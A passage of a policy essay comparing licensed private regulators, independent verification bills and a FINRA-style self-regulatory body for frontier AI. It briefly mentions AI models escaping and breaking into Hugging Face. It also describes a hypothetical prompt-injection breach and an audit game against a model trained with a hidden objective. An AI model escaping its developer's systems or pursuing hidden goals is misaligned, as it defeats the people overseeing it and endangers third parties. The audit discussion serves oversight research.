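A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, each with its own requirements. Clark and Hadfield's 2019 paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* describes a precedent in medical devices. Since 2017, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have accepted a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private company, and officials watch some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But popularity with manufacturers is weak evidence of safety, and Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the programme worked.

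### Dean Ball's voluntary version

In April 2025 Dean Ball, a policy researcher and fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. Each body would certify developers that met its standards and audit them once a year.

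In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort law, so people could not sue it for harm that others caused by misusing the model. If a criminal used a certified model to write ransomware, the hospital he attacked could not sue the developer. If the model itself escaped from the developer's computers and attacked the hospital, the hospital could still sue, so the safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. A developer would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

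Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, noting that a fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also objects that juries would have to settle technical questions on which experts disagree, and that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he adds that liability can encourage a developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger to keep quiet about it, so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

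The telephone comparison is imperfect because a phone company can't easily make a phone that refuses to place a fraudulent call, whereas developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to do this well, and under Ball's plan the private body would have to supply that reason instead. Ball offers lawmakers a more cautious option, in which the full safe harbour would apply only to harms below a threshold such as $500 million. Above that threshold, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise.

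### A certificate, a breach and a lost licence

Ball's post follows an invented developer, "Ganthropic", through his system. Ganthropic chooses to have a private body called ARO certify it. ARO has a reputation for being easy-going, so it also does business with a second developer, "BlopenAI". Both developers gain protection from lawsuits.

Ganthropic then releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. A reliable defence exists, but it needs a lot of computing power, which Ganthropic is short of. An attacker uses the flaw to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. State attorneys general investigate and find that ARO had privately agreed to overlook some of Ganthropic's faults.

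When the government withdraws ARO's licence, every developer that ARO certified loses its protection at once. BlopenAI, which has done nothing wrong, can apply to another body, but Ganthropic may not find one willing to take it on. Ball intends the threat of this shared penalty to work before any breach, by giving BlopenAI a reason to avoid ARO, however convenient ARO is.

The victims in this story could probably sue Ganthropic, because a secret agreement looks like deceit. They would be worse off if ARO had simply been careless and Ganthropic had believed its audit. Then nobody except perhaps ARO, which might have little money, would have to compensate them for the stolen data, unless withdrawing the licence also cancelled Ganthropic's protection for harm already done.

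### What legislatures have done with the idea

Fathom turned Ball's approach into model legislation and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations. Fathom proposes that courts presume a verified company met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. Victims could try to rebut that presumption, so the protection is weaker than a full safe harbour.

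California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was closer to Ball's original. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Virginia ordered a study of the private-regulator model in April 2026.

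Connecticut is the only state known to have put the idea into law. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026), written in April, before final passage, describes a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five verifiers, and developers can choose whether to use them.

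A company could show its certificate to the court only when a private person sued it for injury or property damage of a type the certificate covered. It could not use the certificate against the state's attorney general, or if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored the verifier's corrections. These limits avoid most of the dangers of a safe harbour, but they give a developer much less reason to seek certification.

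Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would require verification for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

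| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | Yes, the largest ones |
| Who defines an acceptable result? | Government | Mostly the private bodies | Each verifier proposes a definition and the state approves it | Congress, in general terms |
| What does the developer gain? | Permission to operate | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Evidence for use in some private lawsuits | Compliance with the law |

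In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June, Fathom now supports compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property. The distinction is sensible because a careless developer can decline a voluntary scheme, which matters much more if its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Choosing the most lenient regulator

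Under Ball's plan, a developer would choose and pay its own certifier. LawAI considers this conflict of interest the central flaw in the current proposals, including the FRONTIER Act.

Suppose a strict certifier would cost a developer $60 million a year more than a lax one, mostly in delayed releases and extra testing, and the developer would lose $500 million if the government withdrew its certifier's licence and it lost its safe harbour. The developer saves money by choosing the lax certifier unless it expects more than a 12% chance each year that the government will withdraw that certifier's licence, and regulators rarely act that often.

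The credit rating agencies show the risk of giving private evaluators a regulatory role. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and investors paid for the ratings to learn which bonds were safe. From the 1930s, American regulators used the ratings to restrict what banks could buy. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies and governments that issued the bonds, and in 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a few approved agencies. Issuers then needed good ratings to reach many large buyers, and they could choose which agency to pay for them.

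Before 2008, banks that bundled risky mortgages into securities could take the same bundle to several credit rating agencies and hire the most generous. Many of these securities got the top rating, AAA, and fell to junk status soon after borrowers stopped paying. A congressional inquiry put much of the blame on the agencies.

Clark and Hadfield raise the case of the credit rating agencies themselves and blame weak supervision. The SEC approved the agencies without overseeing their work and protected them from lawsuits over bad ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the market, and so many rules relied on their ratings that nobody believed the government would withdraw their approval. Concern for their reputations did not keep their ratings strict either.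 After errors damaged Standard & Poor's standing, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

A licensing agency that tested results would avoid some of these mistakes, but private regulators of frontier AI would have the added problem of very few clients. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition among regulators is hard to sustain with only two or three developers. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three private regulators split those six equally, each would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one.

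### How to pay regulators so that they stay strict

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a regulatory market to find which government payments would keep private regulators strict. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit of profit. In their main example, a strict regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and a lax one catches none.

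The simulation has 50 companies and 50 regulators, which gradually copy whichever of their peers are doing best. Companies see how strict their regulator is before they decide how careful to be. Some are always careful, some never are, and others are careful only when their regulator is strict. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and usually wins the market, but it risks a disaster. A strict regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a careful one.

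The table shows what a regulator earns from each kind of payment when companies are careful only under a strict regulator. The payment is 1.2 units per company.

| Payment from government | Strict regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| The same for every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Paid to all, but taken back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

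The bounty doesn't keep regulators strict, although it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies behave well under a strict regulator, so the regulator has nobody to catch and can't recover the cost of its testing. It then becomes lax, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

The last payment, called a "Vigilant Incentive", rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe work. It keeps regulators strict if it is larger than the extra cost of good testing, here 1 unit. But if companies become careful out of habit, whoever regulates them, a lax regulator keeps the full 1.2 while a strict one keeps only 0.2. Some regulators then cut back, and unsafe companies return. Many regulators in the simulation stayed strict, but not all.

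Bova and colleagues emphasise that the government must be able to discover breaches that regulators miss, because otherwise it can't take money back from them. Their model assigns companies to regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it shows how to keep a regulator strict once it has a client, but not how to stop the client from leaving. A scheme funded by developers could copy the financial penalty by withholding part of each regulator's fee for several years and paying it only if no missed breach was discovered.

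### Taking the choice away from developers

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of revoking verifiers' licences. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems. The department would also revoke a licence when new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, which reduces the risk of locking in outdated tests.

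But the threat becomes harder to carry out as a lenient verifier gains clients, because officials would have to leave all of them without a certificate. Financial auditing had a similar problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most big companies. When one of them, KPMG, was caught selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled with it in 2005 instead of putting it on trial, partly for fear of reducing the four to three. Fining a verifier, or suspending its licence for new clients only, would be easier and therefore a more believable threat.

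Assigning a regulator to each developer would directly address the conflict of interest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this approach with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own. In a two-year experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed on its own.

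Fathom reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal included shared funding for evaluators and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient one, while OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors. Having an agency assign regulators would remove developers' freedom to choose, which Hadfield and Clark expect to drive regulators to invent cheaper and better methods. The agency could preserve some competition by giving more assignments to the regulators that did best in its own tests.

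Limiting developers' ability to switch regulators is a milder remedy, but it also conflicts with the original design, which lets them switch easily. A developer that can leave at any time can punish a strict regulator immediately. A fixed three-year contract would prevent this, though the regulator would still worry about renewal in the final year unless the law forbade renewal. Public companies in the United States already have to announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI would at least let outsiders see which developers had left after a bad report.

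### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

LawAI would replace chosen certifiers with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judged a developer's risk would lose money by underestimating it. Suppose an insurer sells $2 billion of cover and thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay it all. It must charge at least $40 million a year to break even. If the real chance is 3%, it loses an average of $20 million a year at that premium. A certifier that made the same mistake would still collect its fee and would lose nothing unless the government found out.

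A developer would still look for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that ignored danger to win its business would risk its own capital. Insurers also benefit when their clients become safer. LawAI points out in another article that car insurers have offered safety training, monitored how clients drive and invested in research on headlight design.

Insurers can misjudge risks even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008 the American insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, charged far too little for it, and needed a government rescue that began with a loan of $85 billion. An insurer also has no financial stake in losses above the limit of its cover. If a disaster caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay 4% of it.

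Insurers lack records of past losses from AI. They also can't see which models their clients are running or whether the safeguards their clients describe exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Early cyber policies mostly covered data breaches, LawAI explains, because state laws required companies to report breaches, which gave insurers figures to work from. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would help for the same reason, though much less with catastrophes.

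Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure against the largest disasters. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on their risk. This would solve the shortage of private capital, but officials would have to price the risk, which requires the expertise that private regulators are supposed to supply.

A safe harbour that protects certified developers from lawsuits works against all these schemes. An insurer pays only when a court could hold its client responsible, so this protection also removes the insurer's reason to monitor the developer.

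### Judging results without the regulators' expertise

If cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as often as others in similar traffic, government officials can easily see it in the crash figures. The worst dangers of frontier AI don't produce such figures. Suppose developers under a strict regulator together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 95% chance. Officials who looked only at accidents would almost certainly renew both licences.

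Numerical targets are possible when the thing measured is easy to count. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires generative AI services to refuse at least 95% of questions from a bank of forbidden ones and no more than 5% from a bank of permitted ones. A company can tell whether it has passed, but the score measures only refusals on a particular list. A model might do well on it and still answer forbidden questions that are phrased differently.

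American lawmakers have left the target vague. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations specified how much economic benefit justifies a given chance of mass death, the verifiers would decide that in private. In Connecticut, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and the commissioner decides whether to approve them. Both arrangements bring back the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark wanted to remove.

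A government could check a regulator's skill more directly than by counting accidents. It could train a model with a hidden fault, give it to every licensed regulator, and see which of them found the fault. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Such a test is fairer to regulators than waiting for a disaster, and it would work well with Bova's payments because officials would know exactly what a regulator had missed. Its main limitation is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

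The designers of these tests would need nearly as much skill as the regulators taking them. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to hire technical experts, but expect it to need fewer because officials might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage is real for an industry like banking or recruitment software but mostly disappears for frontier AI, where an agency able to judge five private regulators could probably inspect six developers itself. The better reasons to use private regulators for frontier AI are that they can pay engineers competitive salaries and replace an outdated test without a public rulemaking.

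## A self-regulatory organization for frontier AI

Congress could create one body that every frontier developer has to join, instead of licensing several private regulators that compete for clients. American brokerage firms already belong to such a body, FINRA. In 2026 a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the Treasury secretary all backed a version for AI. Much of the case for self-governance also applies to this design, since the industry supplies the money and much of the expertise, and the body can change a test without an act of Congress. But a government agency supervises the body, so it depends less on the developers' good intentions.

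### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to police their own members, under the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and the next year they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

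According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, funded by industry fees, that is almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from inside it. Small firms elect three of the industry governors and large firms elect another three, so the biggest firms can't fill every seat.

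FINRA's staff draft its rules, and the SEC approves them after public comment, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

If FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage has charged its customers hidden fees, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay the customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion normally closes the business, because a firm can't deal with the public without belonging to FINRA.

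### Odd eighths and Bernard Madoff

In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD ran, almost never used odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8, when quoting prices for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. Because dealers quoted in eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price could have been 12.5 cents, but this practice kept it at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore paid the dealers at least $250 instead of $125.

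The NASD had failed to stop the practice, and the dealers who profited from it strongly influenced how the NASD disciplined its members. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, made it spend $100 million on better enforcement, and required more seats for the public on its board. The dealers later paid customers about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

Bernard Madoff, whose $65 billion fraud collapsed in 2008, had been chairman of Nasdaq. FINRA had examined his brokerage without discovering the fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings for years. FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards.

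Critics still say that FINRA is too secretive and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. It can also bar brokers who refuse to answer its questions, and they generally can't rely on the constitutional right to silence because FINRA is legally a private body. Thomas notes that, despite the scandals, the SEC has compared the model with alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses.

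### From a law student's article to a draft order

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, made the first of the 2026 proposals on 29 April. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and turn the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group founded in 2023, into a body with compulsory membership and binding rules. He argued that no developer would then lose business by investing in safety, because its rivals would have to meet the same standard.

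In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal law. Google modeled its proposed body on FINRA's structure and called it a "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the body he proposed would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition of selling in the market. Developers would pay for it. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would also work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers, and could slow the industry if necessary.

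Within days, Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Bessent's support gave the idea a real chance, but few details were public. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says it was unclear how the regulator would test models or who would fund it.

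At the end of July, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) filled in many of the missing details. Every developer that maintained a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join, and the agency, rather than the members, would update that threshold. Models, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. The agency could set a deadline for a rule on a particular danger and write its own if the response was inadequate. Each developer's safety officers would sit on a joint committee that could warn the board directly. They might also need a licence from the self-regulatory organization to sign off on tests, which would give them a professional reason to refuse if a manager pressed them to approve a bad one.

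The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

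OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

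The lack of a supervisor was partly the government's choice. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of the report by 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

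The companies had discussed possible leaders such as Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

By 6 December the three companies had announced neither a launch nor a chief executive. The government had meanwhile moved ahead on one of the authority's planned tasks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the six signatories of the White House Accord also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.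 Unless the authority opens within weeks, the companies will choose their auditors before it can certify any.

The table compares FINRA with four of the designs.

| | FINRA | Thomas, July | Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules or tests? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The body's staff, with agency approval | The body, with government agencies and laboratories | Undecided in public | The body |
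| Who can stop a product or firm? | FINRA and the SEC | The body and the agency | Nobody at first; later, possibly the body | Undecided in public | Nobody, under the plans so far |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Computing providers, through a levy | Mostly developers | Undecided in public | Not announced |
| Who sits on the board? | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Two or three more independent than industry governors | Independent experts, open-source representatives and probably developers | Undecided in public | Not announced |
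| Must developers join? | Yes, if they deal with the public | Yes, except foreign firms, which must obey but can't vote | Not at first | Undecided in public | No |

The Treasury-backed plan shared FINRA's most important feature, a federal supervisor. Hassabis wanted one too. The Standards Authority is the only design in the table without a federal supervisor, though its founders named FINRA as their model.

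### What the body loses without a supervisor

Suppose the Standards Authority writes a test for whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and one founding company's new model fails it two weeks before launch. The company might delay the launch, argue that the test is out of date, or leave the authority and release the model anyway. The other founders could criticise it publicly but couldn't stop the release. Under Thomas's plan, the self-regulatory body could suspend the model, and the developer could appeal to the board, the agency and a court. If the body's staff ignored the failure, the agency could act on its own.

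A supervisor also improves the rules before they take effect. Investors and small brokers can object to a proposed FINRA rule during the SEC's approval process, and the SEC can reject a rule that is too lax. The founders of the Standards Authority have no obligation to hear from smaller rivals or the public. They would also lack the antitrust protection that a supervised body can have, so jointly imposing strong penalties would expose them to legal risk.

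The American electricity industry has operated under both voluntary and compulsory standards. After a blackout in the north-east in 1965, power companies founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, that wrote voluntary standards. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees that a company had let grow too close, and the failures that followed cut power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the voluntary standards and recommended making them compulsory. Congress did so in 2005. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal commission approves them and companies can be fined up to $1 million a day for a violation.

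Thomas accepts that a voluntary body could come first. As a stopgap, he suggests that the president sponsor an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, that the new body send its tests to CAISI for approval, and that federal agencies buy only from companies that comply. The Standards Authority could add government approval of its tests and the federal purchasing rule later without changing much else.

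Experts in public regulation tend to insist on public supervision. Tom Wheeler, the former head of the Federal Communications Commission, accepts standards that industry helps to write. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin (2024) proposed a supervised process for developing them, continuing oversight of compliance, and a market that rewards firms for exceeding them. The Standards Authority would supply at most the standards. Steele (2026), in an article on financial crises for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, similarly concludes that self-regulatory organizations can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. The odd-eighths case supports this conclusion, since the NASD reformed only after the SEC intervened.

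Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who proposed outside funding for the standards in a Council on Foreign Relations article, would go further. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, told the Lawfare podcast that "we need more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments". Their concern also applies to a supervised body, because an agency that receives a finished draft from experts may struggle to see what the experts left out.

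### Can a private body use government power?

A body that can block a release uses a power that normally belongs to government, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, with the agreement of most miners, set working hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a later law under which coal producers proposed prices and a federal agency made the decision. This limit, called the private nondelegation doctrine, allows private bodies to help an agency as long as the agency stays in charge.

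Recent cases have tested how much control the agency needs:

- **Horse racing.** In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing and enforcing rules on doping and track safety, under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the commission could not rewrite the authority's rules. Congress added that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rulemaking system but rejected the authority's power to enforce the rules, while two other appeals courts upheld the law.
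- **FINRA.** In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast-track process. It held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, in which the firm had asked for more.
- **Telephone subsidies.** Later that month the Supreme Court upheld, by 6 to 3, a fund for which a private company estimates how much telephone companies should pay. The federal agency made the final decision, so the company's role was lawful. The Court then set aside the three horse-racing rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider them.

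A self-regulatory organization can therefore write rules with fairly little constitutional risk if an agency can change as well as approve them. The law on enforcement is less settled. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) accepted that frontier AI poses real risks that existing agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate, and saw the appeal of FINRA's speed and expertise. But it warned that Congress can't "copy and paste FINRA" into AI. Proposals bundle together writing rules, auditing, investigating, judging disputes and punishing, and Cato wants each considered separately because they raise different constitutional problems.

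That advice would change Thomas's design only a little. The body's staff could test models and examine companies, since private auditors already do similar work. An order to stop a release would be riskier. The Alpine judges worried that a firm might go out of business before the SEC could review its case, and a developer could argue that a three-month ban on a model that will be obsolete in six months does similar damage. It would be safest for the agency to sign each order before it took effect. That would take days if the agency had staff who understood the test, and much longer otherwise.

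Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise self-regulatory organizations but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for cyber and biological tests. He would instead build the agency around CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department.

The constitutional rules also make the body easier for a president to influence. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the supervising agency would answer to the White House. Thomas expects the body's own board, which the president couldn't dismiss, to provide independence. But the more power the courts require the agency to have over the body, the less independent the board would be in practice. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could rewrite rules, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review disputes.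 Gadinis, who opposes an AI regulator under White House control, would have more reason to accept the scheme if Congress included those limits.

The Standards Authority avoids the constitutional objection because it has no government power to misuse. If its rules were legally binding, the objection would apply again.

### Six members instead of 3,000

FINRA can lose a member without much trouble. Its budget averages about $430,000 per member firm, though large firms pay far more than small ones. If six developers split the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 17% of the body's income. A developer that could leave, or persuade Congress to cut the fees, would have considerable influence over the staff.

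The total cost would be small compared with the industry's revenue. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good engineer, 200 engineers would cost $200 million, about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate. Testing would also need a lot of computing power. In April Thomas wanted to charge developers fees, but by July he preferred a levy on companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would spread the burden and reach foreign models that run on American servers. It would do less to weaken the largest developers' influence, because Google is one of the main suppliers of computing power.

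Expulsion would be a weak threat. FINRA mostly expels small firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty ever, but Robinhood stayed in business. Expelling OpenAI would cut off more than a billion users, and few officials would allow it. Smaller penalties are more credible. Thomas suggests extra tests for a borderline model and stricter monitoring for a repeat offender, with the agency reserving suspensions and large fines for major violations.

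He also expects rivals to enforce the rules against each other, since some developer will always gain when another has to meet a standard it finds difficult. The odd-eighths case gives reason to doubt this. Nasdaq's dealers competed for the same customers, and any of them could have won business by narrowing its price gap, yet for years almost none did. With six developers, a governor from one company who votes to delay a rival's model knows that the rival will soon vote on his own company's model. Some members also own stakes in others, as Google does in Anthropic.

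The defenders' best reply is that a small industry is easier to watch. Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but an agency, journalists and rival engineers would all be watching the same six companies. Thomas adds that compliance costs would do little to keep out newcomers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build. That is a good answer for companies at the frontier, but a weaker one for smaller companies that fall under the rules because the threshold is out of date.

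### How large members could control the board

The independent majority is supposed to prevent the developers from controlling the board, so it matters a great deal who chooses the independent governors. In Thomas's July design, a candidate needs the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones.

On a board with six industry governors and eight independent ones, any three industry governors could block a candidate, because the other three would fall short of the required majority of industry governors. They couldn't put an ally on the board against the independent governors' wishes. But over time every independent governor would be someone most of the industry governors had accepted, and a scientist who had called for a pause would probably never get a seat.

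Thomas wants the industry to approve the independent governors so that companies respect them, and the agency could veto candidates it thought too friendly to the industry. Congress could keep most of that respect with a narrower rule that lets the industry reject two candidates for each seat but requires it to accept the third, much as lawyers can reject a limited number of jurors.

### Developers who stay outside

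The Standards Authority's first round of evaluations is not expected to cover Meta or most open-source developers, though the authority's standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks that decide this, so companies could be subject to rules their competitors wrote. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

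His complaint conflicts with the worry about unregulated outsiders. Outsiders can undercut the members if they don't have to obey the rules, but if they do have to, they need a say in the rules, or at least an agency that will listen to their objections.

Finance took decades to settle how to treat brokers who didn't join the NASD, its self-regulatory body. For years the main reason to join was that members could deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. From the mid-1960s the SEC regulated non-members directly, until Congress required them to join in 1983. A law for frontier AI could require membership or have an agency regulate non-members directly. Direct regulation would suit a company that didn't trust a body its rivals ran.

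Neither method works well for foreign developers. Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote, because Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American safety rules or see classified tests. American cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model unless the body had certified it. For open-weight models, the agency would keep a register of versions that had passed tests at public expense, and a business using one would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. He admits that determined individuals could still download any model they liked. His rules would mainly govern businesses, which he thinks account for most use and much of the risk.

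### Does the industry need seats on the board?

Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator the same advantages, including high pay, industry funding and faster procedures. But he argues that it never has, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organizations with these features.

Congress has come closer than he suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales. After the Enron scandal, Congress took oversight of company auditors away from the accounting profession and in 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit funded by industry. For years the board paid its members annual salaries of more than $500,000. The SEC appoints the five members, and no more than two may be accountants. A similar board for AI would keep the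 high salaries and industry funding. Developers could still advise it on technical matters but would have no vote.

The main argument for giving developers a vote on the board's rules is that people who help write a rule may follow it more willingly and warn earlier that it has stopped working. A developer serving only as an adviser could give the same warning, but might try less hard if the board could ignore its advice.

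By December, the serious bills in Congress had moved away from FINRA's model. Hashim and colleagues describe three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.
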